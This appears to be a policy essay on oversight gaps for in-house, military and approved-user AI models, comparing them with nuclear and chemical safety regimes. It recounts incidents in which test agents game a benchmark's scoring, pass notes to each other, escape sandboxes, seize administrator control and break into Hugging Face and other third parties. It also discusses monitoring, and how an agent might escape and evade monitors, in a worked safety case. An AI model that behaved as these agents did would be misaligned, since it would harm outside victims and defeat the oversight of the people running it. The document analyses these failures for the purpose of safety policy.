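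The users of in-house models are also known, which is a good reason to drop filters meant for strangers. But staff can do things customers can't. Kwon and Casper note that an employee with the right permissions may be able to rewrite a model's instructions or connect it to other AI systems. The argument from known users also applies only to people's actions. An AI agent may take thousands of steps that no employee has read, and the staff's good character is little evidence of what it will do on its own.

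Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A report on an unreleased model could reveal to rivals how its maker trained it, or show foreign spies that it is worth stealing. Regulators of banks and medicines handle comparable secrets, so this is a reason to protect the reports rather than not to write them. But a regulator needs secure offices and staff who understand the reports, which is more than one adviser in an emergency services office can provide.

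Companies also gain from moving fast, which makes their judgement harder to rely on. Cutting a powerful model off from the internet and watching its users closely costs money and slows research, so a rival that skips these steps may get ahead. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used in-house should face the same safety and security requirements as a comparable model on sale. That is roughly right for security, monitoring and incident reports, but it makes much less sense for filters that would stop a company's own biologists from testing what information the model can provide.

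### Why EU law leaves out armies

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor's targeting system as well as an army's.

Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a model to the public keeps its duties for that product even if an army also buys it, but the army's own use stays outside the Act. The end of Recital 24, which DATUREX reproduces, exempts that use even if the maker designed the product for civilians. The army still gets some benefit from the tests that the maker did for its other customers, which the Act would not require for a system built for the army alone.

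Recital 24 gives two reasons for excluding military use: the legislators preferred international law, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). The treaty argument explains well why the *EU* doesn't regulate armies, but it gives a member state no reason to leave its own army unregulated.

International law only partly fills the gap. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be illegal to use, but each country does this itself. The protocol doesn't require anyone to report a dangerous software fault to an outside body.

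The exclusion may also be narrower than its wording suggests. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points to rulings by the EU's top court that EU law can still apply when a government's security measures impose duties on private companies. A future ruling could therefore bring some systems back within the Act. It is also hard to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from ordinary public security, which it largely covers. An AI system that searches phone records for terrorists, for example, might fall under either.

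### The Pentagon's own rules

The US Defense Department wrote its own main rule on AI weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or ban weapons that choose their own targets.

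The 2023 version requires realistic testing. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development begins, and from a similar group before troops get them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship while a sailor supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

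These internal rules are serious, and in one respect stricter than the state AI laws, because senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon. But those officials all work for the department that wants the weapon, much like the safety committees that the Drell panel criticised in 1990. The directive also covers only weapons, so an AI model that helps analysts search intelligence files, or suggests targets for an officer to approve, may never go through its reviews.

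### Anthropic's limits on military use

Claude was one of these less regulated systems. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and analysts used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's conditions ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

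On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage US systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

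The department argued, partly on democratic grounds, that the government should decide how to defend the country, within laws that Congress passes, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. It also said that it had no plans to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI that can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a picture of someone's life.

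The department has the better argument about who should decide. Anthropic is unelected and has commercial interests, and a company can't see much of what happens on a classified network. But the authority to use a model doesn't make the model reliable. A well-trained officer may know a lot about targets and still not know how often the model mistakes an ambulance for a truck, while the model's maker may have test results that suggest an answer.

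A supplier's contract is also a weak safeguard, because the customer can threaten to switch suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. If Congress legislated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, those limits would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and elected representatives would have set them.

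## AI systems run with fewer safeguards by developers and approved users

Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, but it and other AI companies routinely switch off safeguards for people they trust. Their own researchers, outside testers and some customers get models that will do things the public versions won't.

OpenAI described the safeguards on its public products in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in:

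- *Classifiers* are filters that look for dangerous requests, such as requests for help with hacking, and block them.
- *System prompts* are standing instructions from the company. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, they encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.
- *Auto-review* is a Codex setting in which a second model checks risky actions before the first model takes them.

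Classifiers mostly protect other people from the user. System prompts and auto-review also protect them from harmful things the model may do that no user asked for.

Researchers have to switch off the classifiers to measure a model's dangerous abilities. But that is a weak reason to remove the safeguards against the model's own actions, since a researcher can ask a model to attack a practice target and still tell it to leave everything else alone. OpenAI ran its models without the product version of any of the three safeguards in the tests that led to the break-in.

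### How far ahead the in-house models are

Staff also use more capable models than the public can buy. The fullest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a California nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it takes no payment for its work, though AI companies let it use their models. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff.

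The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found three recent models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, more than three months before METR published its findings on November 5.

METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the AI developer it studied, combined into one index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before recent in-house models were added, so people who saw only the released models would have underestimated the growth. Over a year, that difference equals about ten weeks of progress at the old pace. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be noise.

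Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable in-house model reported a larger gain, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people can be poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

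Even if the staff are right, being 12 times as productive doesn't mean making progress 12 times as fast. Suppose that half the time it takes to improve a model goes on work that AI can speed up, and half on experiments that run no faster than before. The overall speed-up would then be:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

If AI made the staff six times as productive, progress would be about 1.71 times as fast. Doubling their productivity from six times to twelve would speed up progress by only about 8%.

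None of these figures directly measures how much more dangerous an in-house model is than the best public one. METR may have seen evidence on related questions that it could not publish, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also denied a few requests for data. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material, but it warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

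Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but not to stop an official from reading them in private. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Outsiders need this information because they guess badly without it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, although its members study AI progress for a living.

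Dario Amodei has suggested that an AI company should have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes also requiring the company to give the public access to the model for at least 90 days of that wait. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, so if each helped to build the next, the rule would have slowed the company considerably.

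Public release would probably expose some faults sooner, since millions of people would try things staff hadn't thought of. But it would also give strangers a powerful model earlier. The company could add filters to prevent misuse, but then the public would be testing a different system from the one staff use.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as *agents*, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public, but OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards for these tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to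 GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR.

Each agent ran in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied the agents with software, and the agents repeatedly found ways to misuse it. OpenAI gives these dates:

- **May 12–13:** During training, agents that could not reach the files they needed began leaving notes for each other in the shared service.
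- **May 26:** Some agents reached the internet through the service. At about this time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to agents that were misusing the service during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5:** After the agents' activity had crashed the service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
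- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.
- **July 8:** Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private collections of code and gained administrator control of a group of its computers. They also used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a hosting company. The victims were third parties, as OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

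Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

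On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation, and on July 20 staff realised that their agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

OpenAI admitted its role soon after discovering it, but that discovery came nine days after the attack began. According to Shavell, injurers have too little reason to take care when victims can't identify them, and in this case even OpenAI didn't know at first that it was the injurer. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help, but a smaller victim might not have.

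### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass their test and apparently did not mean to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Greenblatt found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

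This resembles the cheating at Malmstrom, where missile officers faced pressure for perfect scores. The officers could have passed honestly, but some of the agents probably couldn't. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour in training, where the research model probed forbidden systems more often over time.

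About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. Human colleagues also sometimes fail to report each other, but they have different upbringings and consciences. Most of these agents were copies of a single model, so a fault in its training could affect hundreds of them. Having agents check each other's work would therefore protect much less than the two-person rule does for missile crews, unless the checker were a different model with different training.

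### Whether people or systems failed

OpenAI's staff showed ordinary competence when they traced the June alert to its source and, in July, closed known weaknesses within about a day. But they misjudged the situation by treating agents that had broken out of their limits as a technical problem to fix and letting the tests go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

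Accountability inside the company also failed. One team saw the message board in May, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand its significance in early July. Outsiders did not have the information, so they could not ask why the tests had resumed.

The design of the tests made both failures more dangerous. In its public summary, OpenAI says the models operated under "reduced safeguards". After the break-in, it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get in Codex. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

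If that ratio had held in July, about 7 agents might have joined the attack instead of 700. That would have been much better, but it might not have been enough, because one agent found the first way into Hugging Face's data and hundreds of others then used it. The result still suggests that OpenAI could have kept some safeguards on, since instructions to stay within bounds need not prevent a model from attacking its assigned target.

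OpenAI has since expanded *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which automated monitors examine a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It claims its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. A second change is therefore more important. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The people running an experiment then have to show that it is safe to continue, much as the Drell panel wanted weapon designers to show that a warhead was safe.

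Outsiders have not checked most of this account. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unusually generous access, sharing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning. But its agreement with them covered only the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, not the earlier warnings, the safeguards or the company's response. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt says the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

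### Other escapes in 2026

Besides the break-in, a company's tests or training affected outsiders in at least one other case. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that an unreleased model had got onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. Transformer calculates that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident. In the meantime, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning what had happened.

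On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. The earliest break-in was in April. Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

| Incident | Operator | Third party | Time to detection | Time to public disclosure |
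|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests, from April | Anthropic | Three organisations | Up to about 4 months | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Test results posted online, by mid-May | OpenAI | GitHub, as the host | Unclear | At least 10 weeks |
| First known internet access through the shared service, May 26 | OpenAI | Hugging Face users whose exposed logins agents used | Noticed at about the same time | 2 to 3 months |
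| Hugging Face attack, July 11–13 | OpenAI | Hugging Face and users of other services | 9 days for OpenAI to learn of its role | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Questions to an outside chatbot, September 20 | OpenAI | The chatbot's provider | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |

Competence is the most obvious problem in Anthropic's case. Its staff are among the world's leading experts on these models, yet they connected tests to real organisations by mistake. A checklist or a second engineer might have caught the error.

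The GitHub case is mainly a failure of accountability to the public. The model caused little apparent harm, and OpenAI acted on the problem internally. But other companies testing similar models could have used the warning in May, when OpenAI's agents were also leaving their first notes in the shared service.

In September, the agent got around a barrier even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences. The company stopped the training run and disclosed the incident within days, so its people seem to have done roughly what they should. This is closest to the kind of accident Perrow described, in which good operators reduce the damage but can't foresee every way it could happen.

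The table almost certainly leaves out many cases. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in a separate report, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, METR's president, Chris Painter, also treated the attack as part of an industry-wide pattern (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

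A company with a longer list wouldn't necessarily be more careless. It might have more agents or look harder for problems, just as a military unit that tests for drugs more often will remove more people. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per million agent tasks and some check on how many incidents each company misses.

### Companies that stopped without being forced to

Defenders of the companies can point to several sacrifices that no law required. OpenAI withdrew the model that had posted to GitHub and did not bring it back for in-house use until it had improved the safeguards. An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer thought it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so set back its own research.

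On July 25, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model responsible and of models derived from it. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

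These decisions are evidence of responsibility. A company that cared only about speed would have kept training. OpenAI took a few weeks to stop the model that had attacked Hugging Face, whereas Strategic Air Command kept nuclear bombers in the air for seven years after the Goldsboro crash.

But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided when its own pause would end. Shutting down a model can also be difficult. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running. If the company had a complete list of its models, an inspector with that list might have found the version sooner.

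Cancelling a release protects customers from a model but doesn't necessarily make it safe, because staff may go on using it in-house, where the Hugging Face attack began. METR's findings also cast some doubt on how much the pauses slowed the industry. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 between August and October, the same months in which Amodei called for companies to slow down. He was asking for a coordinated slowdown, so this doesn't make him a hypocrite. A company that stops alone may fall behind, which is why a careful company might want a rule that also binds its rivals.

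People have caused serious harm with public models too, by getting around their safeguards. Anthropic reported two such cases in 2025. In the first, a criminal used its public coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In the second, reported later that year, a state-backed group used the same tool against about 30 targets.

Public release therefore has dangers that in-house use doesn't. Choosing better employees can reduce deliberate misuse, but it can't keep a model in its sandbox. The agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI asking them to.

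### Customers who get fewer safeguards

Some customers also get models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public in September 2026 and offers approved users the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full cyber abilities.

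The case for such programmes is strong. A hospital's security team may want a model to attack the hospital's network so the team can fix weaknesses before a criminal finds them. If the provider refused everyone, the team would lose a useful defence, while criminals might get similar help from another company's model.

After checking a customer's identity and purpose, an AI provider can log the customer's requests, read a sample of them and withdraw access if it finds misuse. These checks are sensible, but the provider learns much less from them than an Air Force commander learns from seeing his missile crews regularly, and it may never meet the person using the system.

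The person using an approved customer's account may not be that customer, because a correct password or access key proves only that someone has it. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent found 14 users' login details in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. An approved customer's key could leak in the same way.

When a provider approves an organisation, it also approves people it has not checked individually. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider approves 500 organisations and each gives access to 100 employees. If one employee in 10,000 misuses the model or loses control of their account each year, the provider should expect five cases a year. If monitoring catches four, one goes unnoticed. Monitoring matters more here than a slightly stricter identity check, which is why it was so serious that Anthropic's contractors worked for eleven months with both the filters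 and the logging off.

Identity checks don't prevent honest customers from making careless mistakes. Anthropic's own staff accidentally directed their tests at real organisations, and a customer who knows the model less well is probably more likely to make such a mistake. The provider could reduce this risk by training customers or supplying a secure environment for the riskiest work.

Checks on the user also cannot show what the model will do by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is about as trustworthy as an approved user can be. In September, it reported on simulations in which it ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, so nobody was harmed, but a less careful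 tester might have connected the same model to real computers.

Governments can overrule a company's decision about who may use its models. In June 2026, a US order restricted access to Anthropic's models. A government may have good reasons to step in, since it can know things about a buyer that no supplier could find out. But such orders deal with who uses a model, so they don't address cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents responsible had no outside user.

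## What has been used in place of an ordinary regulator

Some operators have gone without an ordinary regulator for decades and have good safety records. Others promised to police themselves and did no better than companies that made no such promise. Comparing them helps show when it is reasonable to trust an operator.

### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactors are the best case for the argument from competence. In December 2024 the Navy was running 97 reactors without the NRC licence that a power company needs to run even one. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually known as Naval Reactors, its plants had by then operated for more than 7,600 reactor-years without harming anyone's health or the environment. There is no public record of a meltdown in any of them.

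The sailors and officers who run the reactors spend 24 weeks learning the theory and another 24 weeks training on a working reactor, where they must qualify before they go to sea. They qualify again on each new ship. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme and ran it for more than 33 years, insisted that operators understand both which switch to press and why a reactor behaves as it does.

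Naval Reactors also has an unusual structure, which would protect safety even if the people were less impressive:

- The director serves for eight years. Under Executive Order 12344, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces, the energy secretary and the navy secretary can end the term early only if both agree.
- The director is responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from design to disposal, and for choosing and training its crew, so he can't easily blame another department.
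- Headquarters keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to monitor the work.

Neither a shipyard manager who is behind schedule nor a single impatient secretary can overrule such a director. An officer who holds the post also becomes a full admiral, unlike the one-star chairman who worried the Drell panel.

Other military reactors help separate the effect of the people from that of the structure. The US Army's SL-1 reactor in Idaho also operated outside civilian licensing. In January 1961 one of its crew lifted a control rod too far by hand, and the explosion killed all three men on duty. The Soviet navy also selected and trained its submarine crews, yet it had several serious reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling at Chazhma Bay in 1985 that killed ten people. These comparisons are rough because the reactors differed in design,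 but they show that military selection and freedom from civilian rules aren't enough to produce a record like the US Navy's.

Naval Reactors' own people have sometimes failed. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring among the instructors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The ring had run for at least seven years before the Navy learned of it from a sailor who had been offered the answers.

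The Navy's 7,600 reactor-years without a meltdown are impressive, but by the rule of three they rule out, with 95% confidence, only meltdown rates above about one per 2,500 reactor-years. The NRC's goal for civilian reactors is four times stricter. Three Mile Island is the only accident of its severity at US commercial reactors in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and a fleet with that accident rate would have about a 22% chance of going 7,600 reactor-years without one. The Navy's reactors may well be much safer than commercial ones, but their record alone can't show that.

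Outsiders can check some of the programme's claims. Naval Reactors has published yearly environmental reports since the 1960s. Foreign governments can measure the radiation in their own harbours when a submarine visits, although this can reveal a leak only after it has happened. The NRC has also reviewed new naval designs, though only as an adviser. But outsiders, including the Safety Board, can't read the logs of near misses.

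The programme has also had time to learn. According to the U.S. Navy, it started up 562 reactor cores of 33 designs in 75 years, an average of 17 cores per design and about one new design every two years. An AI company may replace its best model several times in one year. Unlike Naval Reactors, it also has rivals that could overtake it while it is being careful.

### Power companies that inspect each other

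In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), political scientist Joseph Rees's account of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

INPO's system works roughly like this:

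1. About every two years, a team that includes engineers and operators from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant and watches people work.
2. INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
3. The chief executives of all the companies hear the ratings at a private meeting.
4. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses the ratings to help set their premiums.

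Peer inspectors solve the knowledge problem that Shavell raised, because they understand a reactor about as well as its operator does. They also have a financial reason to be strict. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must help pay for a serious accident at someone else's plant.

For years INPO criticised Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but this peer pressure had little effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that the fault lay with senior management, and the top executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, which could force a stubborn company to act when INPO could not.

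The plants did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The improvement can't all be attributed to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and owners earn more when their reactors keep running.

Two sets of inspectors can also miss the same fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed, and the NRC had let the plant put off an inspection.

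INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential so that staff will speak freely. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from the public because the industry had provided them voluntarily. This confidentiality is tolerable for power plants because the NRC can read the reports and does its own inspections. Without the NRC, the public would have to rely on the industry's own account of how safe its plants are.

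### Chemical companies that promised to improve

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker checks. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents. In the 1990s, they reported their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and a member that fell short faced no real penalty.

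Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed well over a thousand companies from 1987 to 1996, using the chemical releases that US factories must report to the government. They weighted each release by toxicity, compared each factory's total with those of others of its size and industry, and then compared members of the programme with non-members.

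Members of the programme polluted more than average for their industries. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members after the programme began, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Heavy polluters may have had the most to gain from joining, because every member shared the programme's good reputation whether or not it made improvements.

Companies did not join at random, so the study can't prove that the programme slowed its members down. It also measured routine pollution, and the results for accidents may differ. In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' factories released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable factories but had roughly 70% fewer accidents.

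If those estimates are right, the programme worked for the harm that companies suffer themselves. An explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas pollution spreads to third parties. This fits Shavell's model well and suggests that an operator's good record on workplace accidents is poor evidence of how it treats its neighbours.

### Plans that an outsider checks

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a middle course between telling a company which equipment to use and limiting the harm it causes. Under management-based regulation, the government makes the company study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records that an inspector can examine.

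In food safety, for example, a seafood processor works out where its fish could become contaminated, decides which temperatures to check, and logs the results. An inspector with no experience of processing fish can still see when entries are missing.

Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based regulation suited industries in which companies differ too much for one rule to fit them all and officials can't easily measure the result they care about. Both conditions are true of frontier AI. There is some evidence that this approach works. Lori Bennear estimated in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) that US factories released about 30% less toxic material after their states began to require pollution-prevention plans, though the effect faded after about six years.

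A company could write a weak plan, follow it perfectly, and satisfy even the auditors that Illinois will require, so someone has to be able to reject the plan itself.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long used them for nuclear plants. After an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case. A platform can't run until the regulator accepts its operator's case.

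A safety case can also be useless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the paperwork as a formality and missed the danger. Britain then set up a separate regulator for military aircraft despite the secrecy of military work. The Military Aviation Authority is part of the defence ministry but enforces air safety rules independently of the commanders who fly the aircraft.

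An example with invented figures shows what a safety case for an in-house AI model might look like. A company wants its staff to use an unreleased model as a coding agent. It sets a target that an agent should get onto the internet without being stopped at most once in 50 years.

| Step in the argument | Company's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will do 2 million tasks a year | Staff's plans | 2 million tasks |
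| They will try to leave the sandbox in 1 task in 100,000 | Test runs | 20 attempts a year |
| The sandbox will stop 99% of attempts | 300 staged attempts, none successful | 0.2 escapes a year |
| Monitors and staff will stop 95% of escapes in time | Drills with staged escapes | 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years |

The case meets its target with room to spare. An outsider with access to the evidence could still challenge every line below the first.

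The second step assumes that agents behave the same at work as in tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, or real work may include impossible tasks that lead it to cheat, like the ones that the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on most. If the true rate of attempts were ten times higher, an escape would get past everyone once in ten years.

By the rule of three, 300 failed escape attempts do support the 99% figure, but only for whoever made the attempts. If the company tested the sandbox with an older model, the figure applies to that model and not to a newer one.

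The last step has the most serious flaw because it treats the sandbox and the monitors as independent. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox is probably also better than most at hiding what it is doing. If monitors and staff stopped only half of the escapes, one would again succeed every ten years. An outsider might also ask what staff did after the last alert, given how OpenAI's staff handled the one in June.

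If the company were wrong about both the attempts and the monitors, it should expect one successful escape a year. To raise any of these challenges, an outsider needs to see the evidence but doesn't need to know the model better than the company does. The case would protect the public better if the outsider could also reject it.

Dahl would not have left the choice of target to experts, since other people's computers are at risk if an agent escapes once in 50 years.

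### The AI versions in December 2026

AI companies have begun to adopt some of these arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases for its models and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to in-house use, and again before release. It also thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its systems. This is a good way to avoid relying on an older model to test a sandbox, though the results may not hold for a stronger successor.

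The people who review OpenAI's decisions are part of OpenAI. The offshore oil rules also let a regulator reject a company's safety case, which is the step that matters most for third parties.

Anthropic has gone further in opening itself to outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company. They would check whether a company is "actually following" the practices it claims to follow, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. One reason for the promise was the limits of Anthropic's long risk reports. Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted by the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

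By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and laptops at Anthropic and could see roughly what its own risk assessment teams see, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legal advice and the design of the models stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on certain narrow kinds of cuts. METR can publicly complain about the cuts without revealing what they were.

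Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest, which requires it to get Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The largest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass the company into acting, but it can't order anyone to stop a training run.

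Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He has a point. The NRC often keeps only two or three resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, but they can call on specialists at regional offices, and the agency can shut the plant down. METR's six have colleagues too, but even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six see.

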